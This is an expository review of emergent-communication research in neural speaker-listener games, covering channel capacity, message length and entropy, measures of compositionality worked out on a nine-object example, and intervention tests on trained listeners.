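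The failures at an exact fit, where there are only as many possible messages as inputs, are hard to reconcile with the old hypothesis. With two attributes of 100 values each and messages of two symbols from a vocabulary of 100, the obvious solution is to use one symbol per attribute, but none of the runs learned the task. Training also failed at an exact fit with three attributes of ten values each, although it worked with four attributes of five values each.

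Collisions probably explain much of this. If a speaker assigned 10,000 messages to 10,000 inputs at random, about 63% of the inputs would share a message with another input. With 5.9 times as many messages, about 16% would. When there are exactly as many messages as inputs, a speaker can fix the last collision only by finding the single unused message. A speaker with spare messages has many to choose from. Trained speakers don't assign messages at random, but they still have to remove collisions through small adjustments.

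Capacity above the threshold did not reduce accuracy on new combinations, contrary to the 2017 claim. But topographic similarity fell as the channel grew. The researchers consider this a weakness of the measure, because a good measure of structure should not depend much on channel size.

Large language models also have trouble when there are exactly as many possible messages as objects. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had two copies of gpt-5.4-mini play a discrimination game with eight objects and between 4 and 125 possible messages. The models adapted without training, by reading a record of the last 20 rounds, and some could also keep private notes. With exactly eight messages, results varied widely between runs. With three-symbol messages, agents with notes improved from 0.40 accuracy at 8 possible messages to 0.90 at 125, against a chance level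 of 0.25. Agents without notes did best at moderate capacity and then got worse, as the number of possible messages outgrew what 20 rounds could cover. These models already know human languages, so the experiment is weak evidence about networks that start from random weights, but it suggests that the difficulty of an exact match is not limited to gradient training.

### Channel size against network size

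Resnick and colleagues tested their argument about memory on a million inputs, each with six attributes that could take ten values. Messages were strings of 19 to 25 binary symbols. Giving every input its own message takes 20 bits. A compositional code, which gives each attribute its own bits, needs 24, because three bits cover only eight values and each attribute therefore takes four. A 24-bit channel has almost 17 possible messages for every input, so a compositional code in binary needs many more messages than there are inputs. The researchers varied the combined size of the speaker and listener from about 72,000 to 1.5 million weights, and trained each combination of network size and message length ten times with the straight-through estimator.

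They expected structure to appear in networks of intermediate size. Networks with too few weights could not learn even the 60 attribute values, and networks with too many could memorise each training input. Networks in between would have to learn the rule to succeed.

No network solved the task with 19 or 20 bits. The smallest successful networks needed a channel wide enough for the compositional code. Larger networks solved the task with fewer bits, which is possible only with a code that mixes attributes. For instance, seven bits can name any pair of values from two attributes, so 21 bits can cover all six attributes, but then no bit encodes only one attribute. With 24 bits, the best run at every network size above the minimum learned a perfectly compositional code.

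The experiments did not find an upper limit on network size, above which networks would memorise instead of generalising. One run with 971,400 weights got every training input right and every validation input wrong, but such cases were rare, and the largest networks usually handled new inputs well. A smaller version with four attributes gave the same result. Resnick and colleagues suggest that the networks may still have been too small to memorise, or that the set-up may favour structure anyway. They estimate that a lookup table for all million inputs would take on the order of 24 million weights in each network, far more than the networks had. However, the training set contained far fewer than a million inputs, and at least one run did memorise it.

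Network size may also matter. In *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025), networks with smaller hidden layers developed more regular languages. Size did not affect accuracy on new combinations in the 2020 experiments of Chaabouni and colleagues, where networks with one layer of 100 units and networks with two layers of 500 did equally well or equally badly.

### Longer messages or more symbols

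Longer messages and larger vocabularies both increase a channel's capacity, but they have different effects. Denamganaï and Walker (2020), in *On (Emergent) Systematic Generalisation and Compositionality in Visual Referential Games*, used the straight-through estimator to train networks to pick out pictures of a heart that varied in position, angle and size. Their tight channel had one position per attribute and eight symbols, one for each value, plus an end marker. Their wide channel had up to 20 positions and 100 symbols. The wide channel led to higher topographic similarity and higher accuracy for the same amount of training.

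To find out which kind of extra capacity helped, Denamganaï and Walker used pictures with three varying attributes. They varied the maximum message length from 3 to 20 with the vocabulary fixed, and the vocabulary from 9 to 100 with the length fixed. Longer messages mostly went with more structure and higher accuracy. Of the 16 rank correlations reported for length, 12 are significantly positive, and the highest is 0.87. But length did not reliably help on the harder of the two sets of held-out attribute combinations. Of the 16 correlations for vocabulary, three are significantly negative and one is significantly positive, which supports only a weak version of their conclusion that larger vocabularies are detrimental.

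Later experiments also find that a large vocabulary can make the agents' language slightly less structured or less consistent. In *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025), agents communicate while foraging together. The topographic similarity of their messages was between 0.31 and 0.35 with 4, 8 or 16 symbols and fell to 0.25 with 32, while task success stayed at about 97%. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) includes an ordinary speaker-listener system as a baseline. That system regularly used 30 symbols from a vocabulary of 35. With a vocabulary of 500, it regularly used only 64, and its conventions became less consistent.

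### Sending only what the task needs

The entropy of the messages, H(M), measures how much information they actually carry. For a trained speaker that always sends the same message for the same input, H(M) lies between two limits:

entropy of the speaker's input ≥ H(M) ≥ information the listener still needs

In the number game of Kharitonov and colleagues, successful speakers sent little more than the minimum, which was the bits the listener could not see. If the listener sees five of the eight bits, eight different messages are enough, but the speaker could use 256 without penalty. In a second game, the listener had to sort pairs of handwritten digits into between 2 and 100 classes. The messages again carried little more than the class, and much less than the 10 bits that the vocabulary of 1,024 symbols allowed. Changing the vocabulary size made little difference.

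The starting point of training doesn't explain this, because H(M) fell towards the lower limit when it began above it and rose when it began below. The one exception was a listener that could already see all eight bits. The speaker's messages then carried information the listener didn't need, and shuffling them did not affect its answers.

How much a speaker can leave out depends on the game. When a listener must reconstruct every input without error, both limits equal the entropy of the inputs, so H(M) cannot fall below that value. In a discrimination game, the lower limit is often much smaller. Kharitonov and colleagues use this to explain the strange codes that Bouchacourt and Baroni found in 2018. Naming one of about 500 kinds of object takes about 9 bits, whereas comparing the average brightness of two photographs takes far fewer.

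Sending less information also made the networks less prone to fitting random labels. Kharitonov and colleagues gave the digit pairs random class labels, so that a system could score well in training only by memorising them. Networks with a continuous channel memorised almost all the labels within 150 passes through the data. With Gumbel-Softmax at a temperature of 10, training accuracy reached 80% after 200 passes, but at a temperature of 1 it stayed well below 20%. When only half of the labels were random, the networks trained at a temperature of 1 kept their high test accuracy, while the others began to fit the random labels and their test accuracy fell.

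Their explanation is that both networks have to coordinate to memorise labels, which means sending a lot of information through the channel. The effect of adding an extra layer supports this. At the lower temperature, the layer helped the networks memorise only when it was in the speaker, before the channel. Lower temperatures also protected the system against adversarial images, which are altered slightly in the direction that most increases the loss. A temperature of 0.1 gave the most protection.

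These tests changed the noise in the channel during training, not the number of messages, and each message was a single symbol. A discrete channel with a large capacity does not prevent memorising. In the 2022 co-adaptation experiments, listeners overfitted even though they received discrete symbols.

### Long messages, few informative symbols

Low entropy doesn't make messages short. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) trained a speaker and listener on 1,000 inputs. Their frequencies were skewed like those of words in human languages, and the most common input came up 13% of the time. Messages could have up to 30 symbols from a vocabulary of 40, including an end marker. An efficient code would give the shortest messages to the most common inputs and never need more than three symbols, counting the end marker. The networks used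 nearly all 30 symbols for every input and gave the most common inputs the longest messages.

| Code | Average length, weighted by frequency |
|---|---|
| Shortest possible code | 2.29 |
| Arabic words | 3.14 |
| English words | 3.68 |
| Networks with a length penalty | 7.22 |
| Random typing | 21.30 |
| Networks, standard training | 29.40 |

The messages are long mainly because of the listener. An untrained speaker ends its messages at random, so it isn't biased towards any particular length. But the long messages of trained speakers produce widely separated internal states even in an untrained listener, which makes the messages easier to tell apart. The standard loss does not penalise length, so training favours messages that the listener can easily distinguish. The messages also repeat the same symbol many times.

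Adding a cost proportional to message length reversed the pattern, and common inputs got shorter messages. But training converged more slowly, fewer runs succeeded, and very strong penalties prevented communication altogether. Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020), in *LazImpa*, improved on this by changing both networks. Their "lazy" speaker pays for length only once communication already works well, so it can explore long messages first. Their "impatient" listener guesses the input after every symbol, and the loss averages over all its guesses:

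loss = (1/n) × Σ −log q(x | first k symbols), for k = 1 to n

Here *n* is the length of the message and q is the probability the listener gives to the right input. If the listener can identify the input after two of ten symbols, nine of its ten guesses can have almost no loss, but if it needs all ten symbols, only the last guess can. The speaker can therefore lower the loss by putting the useful symbols first, and the length penalty can then remove the rest.

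With both changes, the average message shrank from 29.6 symbols to 5.49, or 3.78 when weighted by frequency, close to the figure for English. Neither change alone was enough. Rita and colleagues also replaced individual symbols at random to see which ones affected the listener's answer. With standard training, only 11% of symbols affected it, roughly three per message.

Neither study can show whether shorter codes are more compositional, because the 1,000 inputs shared no attributes. Elberg and colleagues apply the same idea to pictures with shared attributes, using a listener that rebuilds the scene after every symbol.

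### Three meanings of "bottleneck"

Researchers use the word "bottleneck" for limits on capacity, on entropy and on the examples that a new learner sees. A system can have any one of these without the others. In the earlier example with nine objects, a channel with nine possible messages has just enough capacity to name each object. If the channel instead allows 27 messages and the listener already knows the shape, a speaker that sends only the colour uses 1.58 of the 4.75 bits available, so the entropy is low although the capacity is not. In a third case, the speaker names all nine objects, but a new listener trains on only five of them, chosen to include every colour and shape. The capacity and entropy of the speaker's code are unchanged, but the new listener can work out the other four messages only if the code has regular parts.

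Limiting the number of examples a learner sees directly penalises a holistic code, whereas limits on capacity and entropy still allow one. Simulations that pass a code from one generation to the next rely on a limit on examples, and Elberg and colleagues build one into their system.

Denamganaï and Walker suggest that small training batches could have a similar effect, since each update depends on only a few examples. When the inputs were lists of attributes, batches of about 4% of the training data produced higher topographic similarity than larger ones. The effect was much less clear with pictures.

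## Measuring whether messages are compositional

Topographic similarity is the best-known of several scores for judging how compositional a code is. All of them compare the messages with the attributes of the inputs, but they measure different kinds of structure. The nine coloured shapes are few enough to work out the scores by hand for three lossless codes: the compositional code, the holistic code and the sum-and-difference code.

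The sum-and-difference code comes from Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, who built a version with 31 values per attribute to test whether compositional messages are easier to learn. In the version for the nine shapes, the two symbols are the colour number plus and minus the shape number, modulo 3. Writing 0, 1 and 2 as *a*, *b* and *c* gives these messages:

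| | circle | square | triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **red** | aa | bc | cb |
| **green** | bb | ca | ac |
| **blue** | cc | ab | ba |

### Topographic similarity

Topographic similarity rests on the idea that similar inputs should get similar messages. A program takes every pair of inputs and counts the attributes in which they differ. It also finds the edit distance between their messages, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The score is the Spearman correlation, a correlation between ranks, over all pairs:

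topographic similarity = ρ(distance between inputs, distance between messages)

It is 1 when the two distances rise together perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated.

Nine objects make 36 pairs. Each object shares its colour with two others and its shape with two others, so it differs from four objects in exactly one attribute. This means 9 × 4 / 2 = 18 pairs differ in one attribute, and the other 18 differ in both. With two-symbol messages, the edit distance is the number of positions that differ.

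| Pairs of objects | Number of pairs | Symbols that differ, compositional code | Symbols that differ, sum-and-difference code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differ in one attribute | 18 | 1 | 2 |
| Differ in both attributes | 18 | 2 | 1 |

The compositional code scores 1 and the sum-and-difference code scores −1. Changing only the colour changes both the sum and the difference. Changing both colour and shape changes only the sum or only the difference, because two nonzero changes modulo 3 are either equal, which leaves the difference unchanged, or opposite, which leaves the sum unchanged.

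The score of exactly −1 depends on having three values per attribute. With 31 values, most pairs differ in both attributes and both symbols, and the same rule scores about −0.07, which would be hard to distinguish from the score of an arbitrary code.

### Positional and bag-of-symbols disentanglement

In 2020, Chaabouni and colleagues proposed two scores that look for more specific kinds of structure. *Positional disentanglement* is high when each position of the message carries information about one attribute only. It uses mutual information, I, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For position *j*, let a₁ be the attribute about which its symbol sⱼ is most informative and a₂ the runner-up. The score is the gap between them, divided by the entropy of the symbol and averaged over positions:

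positional disentanglement = average over *j* of [ I(sⱼ; a₁) − I(sⱼ; a₂) ] / H(sⱼ)

In the compositional code, the first symbol gives all 1.58 bits of the colour and nothing about the shape, and its entropy is also 1.58 bits. The second symbol does the same for shape, so the score is 1. In the sum-and-difference code, a message that starts with *a* could describe a red circle, a green triangle or a blue square. Every colour and shape is still possible, so the symbol alone gives no information about either attribute. The score is therefore 0, even though the two symbols together identify the object exactly.

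*Bag-of-symbols disentanglement* does not depend on symbol order. It uses the same formula, but replaces the symbol in each position with a count of how often each symbol of the vocabulary occurs in the message. Chaabouni and colleagues compare codes that score high on it to English phrases such as "cats and dogs", which mean the same in either order. The compositional code for the nine shapes scores 0, because an *a* is as likely to come from "red" as from "circle". If the shapes had their own symbols *d*, *e* and *f*, the code would score 1.

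### Distance from an explicit compositional code

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, starts from a definition used in linguistics, under which the expression for a whole must result from combining the expressions for its parts. His *tree reconstruction error* (TRE) measures how far a real code is from the nearest code that meets this definition. The evaluator first picks an operation for combining parts, written ∗, and a distance δ between messages. A program then searches for the parts that make the combined messages match the speaker's messages f(x) as closely as possible:

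TRE = average over inputs of δ( f(x), part for colour ∗ part for shape )

Suppose that the operation places one symbol for the colour next to one for the shape, and that the distance is the number of wrong symbols. The compositional code has an error of 0. With the sum-and-difference code, even the best choice of parts gets an average of 1.33 of the two symbols wrong, which is no better than guessing.

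The sum-and-difference code has an error of 0 if the operation instead adds the parts position by position, modulo 3. Let the part for colour number *k* be (*k*, *k*) and the part for shape number *m* be (*m*, −*m*). Their sum is (*k* + *m*, *k* − *m*), which is the code's message for that colour and shape.

Andreas proves that if the evaluator may use any operation, every code gets a perfect score as long as no two inputs have the same description. The operation can be a table that lists the right message for each combination, which also works for the holistic code. The evaluator therefore has to restrict the kind of operation in advance. In his own communication experiment, Andreas used an operation that could move symbols between positions but not replace them.

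### Matching symbols to concepts

These scores do not show which symbol means what. Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir (2024), in *Concept-Best-Matching*, count how often each symbol occurs in messages about each concept, such as "red" or "circle". A standard algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing of symbols and concepts with the highest total count:

best-matching score = total count of the paired symbols and concepts / Σ max(symbols in the message, concepts in the input)

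where the sum runs over all messages. The pairing also serves as a dictionary, and its gaps show what went wrong. A symbol may cover several concepts, two symbols may compete for one concept, or a concept may have no symbol. *Context independence*, a 2018 score from *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers*, has a similar aim, but it finds the best symbol for each concept separately.

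The compositional code scores 0.5 on best matching because its three symbols can be paired with only three of the six concepts. It scores 1 if "*a* in first position" and "*a* in second position" count as different words.

### Three codes, five scores

The table includes the holistic code from the earlier example. Best matching treats the same symbol in different positions as different words.

| Code | Topographic similarity | Positional disentanglement | Bag-of-symbols disentanglement | TRE with one symbol per attribute (lower is better) | Best matching |
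|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Holistic | −0.33 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| Sum-and-difference | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.33 |

The sum-and-difference code scores worse than the arbitrary labels on all five measures, even though a short rule generates all its messages. A low score can therefore mean either that a code has no structure or that it has structure the measure does not detect.

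The holistic code's scores are due to chance. Its average topographic similarity over all ways of assigning the nine messages would be 0, but with so few objects a single assignment can score far from 0. In a small world, a score needs a baseline from shuffled codes, like the one Ben Zion and colleagues used for their variance measure.

### How far the measures agree

Chaabouni and colleagues compared their two scores with topographic similarity across all the languages from their successful runs. The rank correlations were weak:

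| Pair of measures | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Topographic similarity and positional disentanglement | 0.08 |
| Topographic similarity and bag-of-symbols disentanglement | 0.38 |
| Positional and bag-of-symbols disentanglement | 0.31 |

All three correlations are statistically significant, but with a correlation of 0.08, a language's rank on one measure barely predicts its rank on the other.

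Some of this disagreement is by design. Chaabouni and colleagues also wrote three small languages by hand, each describing 16 objects with three-symbol messages. The first encodes one attribute in two positions and the other attribute in the third. It has a perfect positional score but a topographic similarity of 0.82, because changing one attribute can change either one symbol or two. Another uses a separate set of symbols for each attribute but lets their positions vary. It scores 1 on the bag-of-symbols measure and 0.43 on the positional one.

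Measures of compositionality can disagree about which of two trained systems is better. Carmeli and colleagues trained speakers to name one of 50 concepts with a single word. A Gumbel-Softmax speaker used 18 words and a quantised speaker used 50. The Gumbel-Softmax speaker scored higher on topographic similarity (0.45 to 0.07), but the quantised speaker scored higher on best matching (0.73 to 0.38) and was more accurate in the game. Topographic similarity probably does poorly here because two one-word messages can only be the same or different, so when a speaker has a separate word for every concept, its messages about different concepts are all equally far apart.

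Even scores with the same name may not be comparable. Kaszyński divides the gap in positional disentanglement by the largest mutual information, I(sⱼ; a₁), instead of the symbol's entropy. Suppose a symbol has an entropy of 1.58 bits and carries 0.2 bits about colour and nothing about shape, so most of its variation is noise. Its position scores 0.13 with the original formula and 1 with Kaszyński's. The score of the holistic code for the nine shapes rises from 0.14 to 0.5, above the 0.4 threshold he uses to call a code compositional. He chose the threshold because the scores in his experiments fell into two groups, one on either side of it, and it may not suit other data.

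The safest practice is to report several measures and say exactly how each was computed. *CtD* reports five, including the disentanglement scores and best matching.

### Synonyms and free word order

Conklin and Smith object that the usual scores penalize variation as if it were a lack of compositionality. In their 2023 paper, reprinted in *Information Structure in Mappings*, they point out that human languages are compositional even though they have synonyms, words with several meanings and flexible word order.

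In the nine-shape example, suppose the speaker has a fourth symbol, *d*, and uses *a* or *d* at random in first place for "red". A red circle may then be *aa* and a red square *db*, which differ in both symbols although the objects differ only in shape, so topographic similarity falls. The first position's disentanglement score drops from 1 to 0.83 because the synonym adds entropy without adding information. Kaszyński's version stays at 1, which favours his formula. Free word order lowers scores more, because a position that sometimes gives the colour and sometimes the shape can't score well under either formula.

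Conklin and Smith measure variation directly, with four scores that run from 0 for a perfectly regular code to 1 for a maximally variable one. *Synonymy* is the entropy of the symbols used for one attribute value, divided by its maximum and taken at the message position where that entropy is lowest. *Homonymy* measures the reverse, how many values one symbol can stand for. *Word-order freedom* is high when no position is reserved for a given attribute, and *entanglement* is high when different attributes share the same positions.

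In one experiment, networks learned to describe simple sentences, such as "Ollie loves Osgood", built from 25 subjects, 25 verbs and 25 objects. Messages had up to six symbols from a vocabulary of 26. In 20 runs for each of three network sizes, the listeners correctly decoded the messages for about 97.5% of new sentences drawn at random. The messages scored low on the conventional measures, with topographic similarity between 0.14 and 0.21 and positional disentanglement between 0.08 and 0.24. The average of the four variation scores was between 0.50 and 0.69, compared with 0.99 for random messages and 0.03 for a perfectly regular language built for comparison. That regular language had a topographic similarity of 0.62, so 1 is not a realistic ceiling for this measure.

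Conklin and Smith conclude that the networks' languages were compositional but varied. They also found that regularity predicted accuracy on a harder set of new sentences early in training, but the link faded once the languages were regular enough for the task. The review *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) accepts their conclusion and suggests there was probably never a real mismatch between networks and people. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) reports synonymy, homonymy and word-order freedom alongside topographic similarity.

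The argument's weak point is that Conklin and Smith treat success on new inputs as evidence of compositionality. They ask how else a listener could understand thousands of messages it has never seen. A listener could do so by learning the sum-and-difference code, whose rule extends to new combinations. That code also scores 1 on all four of their measures, as a random code would, even though its speaker always uses the same message for the same object.

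They have more direct evidence about their own networks. Among the runs with the smallest networks, even the one with the freest word order tended to have verbs at the start of the message, subjects in the middle and objects at the end. We would expect this pattern from a compositional language with some variation.

Other hand-built codes show that the problem goes beyond synonyms. *Neural networks can understand compositional functions that humans do not* (2021) tested a grammar that gives each attribute a block of symbols but rearranges the blocks according to the value of the last attribute. The existing measures, including a version of Andreas's, gave it a low score. The only grammars that scored high were one that joined the blocks in a fixed order and one that rearranged the symbols in the same way for every message.

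Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020), in *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*, ran seven measures on nine codes. Six of the codes had more complicated structure, such as negation, dependence on context or sum-and-difference entanglement. English has such structure too, since a good cook is not simply someone who is both good and a cook. Only TRE, with a learned linear operation, gave high scores to all six. The 2021 result shows that it does not give high scores to every systematic code.

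### When nobody knows the true attributes

The two disentanglement scores, best matching and TRE all require a list of each input's attributes. Shapes3D comes with such a list because a program generated the scenes, but ordinary photographs do not. Andreas notes that without this list, an evaluator would have to discover the parts of the inputs and the parts of the messages at the same time.

Topographic similarity is easier to adapt because it needs only distances between inputs, which can be computed from an image network's feature vectors. But the score then also depends on which images that network gives similar vectors, which may be one reason the score barely changed in the photograph experiments of Rita and colleagues.

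Even when the list of attributes is complete, the score depends on which attributes the evaluator chose. If the nine objects are described by the sum and difference of their colour and shape numbers, the sum-and-difference code gets a perfect positional score and the ordinary compositional code scores 0. That is an unnatural way to describe coloured shapes, but colour itself can be described by hue and brightness or by amounts of red, green and blue. A speaker that sends one symbol each for the amounts of red, green and blue would look entangled to an evaluator who had listed hue and brightness.

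Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, propose a definition that does not need a list of attributes. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Let Z be a set of representations, such as the vectors that a network computes for many pictures, and let W be the strings of discrete symbols that describe them in the shortest overall program. The compositionality of Z is

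C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W)

where K(Z|W) is the length of the shortest program that produces Z when it already has W. The ratio is high when the representations are rich but a simple function can rebuild them from the symbols. A table that lists a separate meaning for every string would be a long program, so arbitrary labels score low.

The definition also has a version for an existing language, in which W is the set of actual messages. This version would probably treat the sum-and-difference code more fairly if applied to a speaker and listener. With 31 values per attribute, a table of arbitrary labels has 961 entries, but the rule for computing the sum and difference stays the same length for any number of values.

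No program can compute K exactly, so any practical score is an estimate that depends on the compression method. If that method used a neural network that learns modular arithmetic poorly, the sum-and-difference code would look complex again. Elmoznino and colleagues outline how to estimate the general version but leave its full implementation to future work. For now, the definition is more useful for explaining what the simpler scores miss than for replacing them.

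### Changing one symbol to see what fails

These scores all describe the relationship between inputs and messages, so they cannot show whether the listener uses the messages' structure or has memorised whole messages. Lazaridou and Baroni draw a similar distinction between *positive signalling*, where messages carry information about what the speaker sees, and *positive listening*, where messages affect what the listener does.

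An intervention tests the listener directly. The experimenter changes or blanks only one position of the message and records which attributes the listener gets wrong. If the first symbol stands for colour and the listener reads it that way, blanking it should reduce the listener's accuracy on colour to chance without affecting its accuracy on shape.

For the nine coloured shapes, an ideal listener that loses the first symbol of the compositional code still gets every shape right, but only one colour in three. With the sum-and-difference code, losing either symbol leaves three possible objects that differ in both colour and shape, so the listener gets each attribute right one time in three. Replacing a symbol also distinguishes the codes. Changing *ca* to *ba* in the compositional code turns a blue circle into a green one, while any single replacement in the sum-and-difference code changes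 both colour and shape.

Chaabouni and colleagues ran this kind of test on two trained languages that both had over 99% accuracy on new inputs. The inputs had two attributes with 100 values each, and the messages had three positions. One language had a positional disentanglement of 0.70 and the other 0.05. They shuffled the symbols in one position across all the messages, so the listener received real symbols in that position that were unrelated to the input. The table gives the percentage of attribute values the listener still got right, where guessing would give 1%.

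| Position shuffled | Language scoring 0.70: attribute 1 | Language scoring 0.70: attribute 2 | Language scoring 0.05: attribute 1 | Language scoring 0.05: attribute 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 89 | 69 | 31 | 18 |
| Second | 100 | 3 | 30 | 25 |
| Third | 1 | 100 | 15 | 20 |

In the language scoring 0.70, the third position carries attribute 1 and the second carries attribute 2. Neither position fully determines its attribute, because the speaker effectively uses only 98 of the 100 symbols in the third position and 96 in the second. The first position resolves the remaining ambiguity for both attributes. The score alone does not show which positions encode which attributes. In the language scoring 0.05, shuffling any position impairs recovery of both attributes.

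Kaszyński used an intervention to check whether a new listener could pick out the part of a message it needed. He froze one speaker with a high positional score and trained a listener on a question the speaker had not been trained on, which was whether ball A is more elastic than ball B is slippery. The listener needed the elasticity symbol from the message about A and the friction symbol from the message about B. Blanking these two symbols reduced accuracy by 14.7 and 15.2 percentage points, while blanking the two irrelevant symbols reduced it by 0.4 and 2.9 points. The result shows that a listener can read the two symbols separately, at least for a speaker chosen because its code was already well separated.

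Replacing a symbol with a blank gives the listener an input it never received in training, so some of its errors may come from unfamiliarity. Shuffling symbols avoids blanks but can still produce messages that the speaker never sends, especially when the channel allows many more messages than the speaker needs. An intervention that lowers accuracy on every attribute is therefore harder to interpret than one that lowers it only on the expected attribute.

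Removing the whole message is even less informative. Lazaridou and Baroni warn that a drop in success after removing the channel does not prove that the agents were communicating, because the channel also adds network capacity, which may have helped them learn in some other way.

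## Does compositional structure arise without added pressure?

The compositional and holistic codes for the nine coloured shapes both allow perfect reconstruction, and a short argument shows that the loss can never separate them. Take any one-to-one rule π that turns each message into another, so that *aa* becomes *cb*, *ab* becomes *aa*, and so on. Make the speaker send π(m) wherever it used to send m, and make the listener read π(m) as it used to read m. Every input then gets the same answer as before, so

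loss(new speaker, new listener) = loss(old speaker, old listener)

Applying this rule to all nine messages turns the compositional code into the holistic one. The argument holds for reconstruction and discrimination games, and for any loss that depends only on the input and the listener's answer. It fails if the loss also depends on the messages, as with a length penalty or a listener that must guess after every symbol.

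### One family in 5,040

Under the relabelling argument, the listener already knows the new mapping from messages to meanings. Real networks have to learn this mapping from separate symbols, in small steps, and some mappings may be easier to learn than others.

Some relabellings make no difference to learning either. Suppose the speaker has a separate head for each position and the listener starts out treating all positions alike. Random initial weights don't distinguish *a* from *b* or the first position from the second, so training is equally likely to reach a given code and the same code with its symbols renamed or its positions swapped. There are 72 such changes, which divide the 362,880 lossless codes into 5,040 families of 72. The compositional codes make up exactly one family, so the question is whether training favours that family over the other 5,039.

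Chance becomes a less plausible explanation for a compositional code as the number of objects grows. With four colours, four shapes and four symbols, only one lossless code in about 18 billion is compositional. Partial structure is far more common. In the nine-object world, 5,112 lossless codes, or one in 71, have at least one position that identifies one attribute exactly, regardless of the symbol in the other position.

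A bias toward compositional structure could come from the networks, if they compute some mappings more easily than others, or from the order in which training finds codes. It could also come from the data, if some properties vary more than others, or from the task, if it rewards some distinctions more than others.

### Prefixes in messages about photographs

Havrylov and Titov found an early sign of structure in their photograph game, where messages could be up to five symbols long. They inspected a small sample of messages. To avoid picking flattering examples, they drew a random photograph of an animal, then randomly drew photographs whose messages began with the same one, two or three symbols. They did the same with food.

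Messages beginning with symbol 5747 were used for pictures of animals, and those beginning with 5747 5747 7125 for a particular type of bear. Pictures whose messages had 5747 in third position had nothing obvious in common. Messages for pictures of food showed a similar pattern.

Havrylov and Titov call this hierarchical coding, and they note that natural languages get their compositionality in other ways. In a hierarchical code, each symbol narrows down what the earlier ones have said, as the digits of a postcode do. Here is one for the nine shapes:

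| | circle | square | triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **red** | aa | ab | ac |
| **green** | bb | bc | ba |
| **blue** | cc | ca | cb |

The first symbol gives the colour. The second gives the shape, but its meaning changes with the colour, so *b* means square for red objects, circle for green ones and triangle for blue ones. A listener trained without blue circles could identify the object as blue from *cc*, but the second *c* would not help with the shape, because it has meant triangle for red objects and square for green ones. The code has a positional disentanglement of 0.5, but its topographic similarity, the best-known measure, is 0 and so captures none of its structure.

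Havrylov and Titov also tested how much the listener depended on single symbols. They removed each symbol in turn and recorded the largest fall in the probability that the listener gave to the right photograph. This fall averaged 0.193 for the invented messages and 0.287 for a listener trained on human captions. They suggest that the invented symbols behave more like letters or syllables than words. The comparison is rough, because the caption listener found the right photograph only 52.5% of the time, far less often than the listener for the invented code.

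### Restricting vocabulary and memory

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) argued in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'naturally' In Multi-agent Dialog* that researchers were too quick to find human-like language in these systems. In their game, one agent sees an object and the other has to find out some of its attributes through a short dialogue. They report several negative results, including that a large vocabulary led the agents to label whole objects. Compositional codes appeared only after Kottur and colleagues cut the vocabulary and removed the answering agent's memory of earlier rounds.

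Memory gives an agent another way to build arbitrary codes. An agent that remembers its first answer can make the meaning of its second answer depend on the first, as in the hierarchical code above. Without memory, it has to give the same answer to the same question. With few symbols available, the natural solution is then to use one symbol per attribute value.

OpenAI's *Learning to communicate* also reports that agents often invented languages without the compositional traits the researchers wanted. Agents with a large vocabulary packed the meaning of a whole sentence into one word. Others repeated a single utterance with gaps in between, like Morse code. To prevent the Morse-like codes, the researchers added a small penalty for each utterance and a preference for finishing quickly, and the agents then developed a larger vocabulary.

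The agents solved their tasks in both projects before the researchers intervened. Success alone therefore gave no sign that the language was compositional.

### Attribute lists and raw pixels

The input also affects how much structure appears. In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018) used REINFORCE to train the same kind of speaker and listener on attribute lists and on images.

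The lists described 463 everyday concepts, such as "cat" and "sofa", with 573 yes-or-no attributes, such as "has a tail". Each image showed one object, which had one of eight colours and one of five shapes. The object's position and the floor colour varied. The image networks were trained from scratch, with success in the game as their only training signal. Lazaridou and colleagues varied the maximum message length in the experiments with lists, and the game itself in those with images. In the table, "different views" means that the object was in a different place in the speaker's and the listener's pictures. "Balanced" means that colours and shapes were equally numerous.

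| Input and game | Candidates | Distinct messages | Training accuracy | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists, up to 2 symbols | 5 | 31 | 92.0% | 0.13 |
| Lists, up to 5 symbols | 5 | 293 | 98.2% | 0.16 |
| Lists, up to 10 symbols | 5 | 355 | 98.5% | 0.26 |
| Images, same view | 20 | 1,068 | 93.7% | 0.13 |
| Images, same view | 2 | 13 | 93.2% | 0.006 |
| Images, different views | 2 | 8 | 86.0% | 0.07 |
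| Images, different views, balanced | 2 | 5 | 90.4% | 0.06 |

The scores are higher for lists than for images, and Lazaridou and colleagues conclude that structured language is most likely to emerge when agents perceive the world as structured. The table can't isolate that effect, since the two kinds of input also differ in their objects, attributes and number of candidates. The game has a large effect even within the image results, where going from 20 candidates to two left accuracy almost unchanged but cut the number of messages from 1,068 to 13 and removed nearly all of the measured structure.

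In the balanced game, the five messages sorted the objects perfectly by colour, regardless of shape. Training could stop there because colour alone gives an accuracy of about 90%. The wrong candidate has the same colour as the target in about a fifth of rounds, and the listener then has to guess and loses half of them. The networks achieved almost exactly this accuracy.

In one version of the game, the speaker's image network had not learned much about shape. When Lazaridou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the network's output, the classifier identified the object's colour 82% of the time and its shape 47% of the time. In the version with 20 candidates, it identified colour 25% of the time and shape 90% of the time. A speaker can't give an attribute its own symbol if its image network hasn't separated that attribute from the others.

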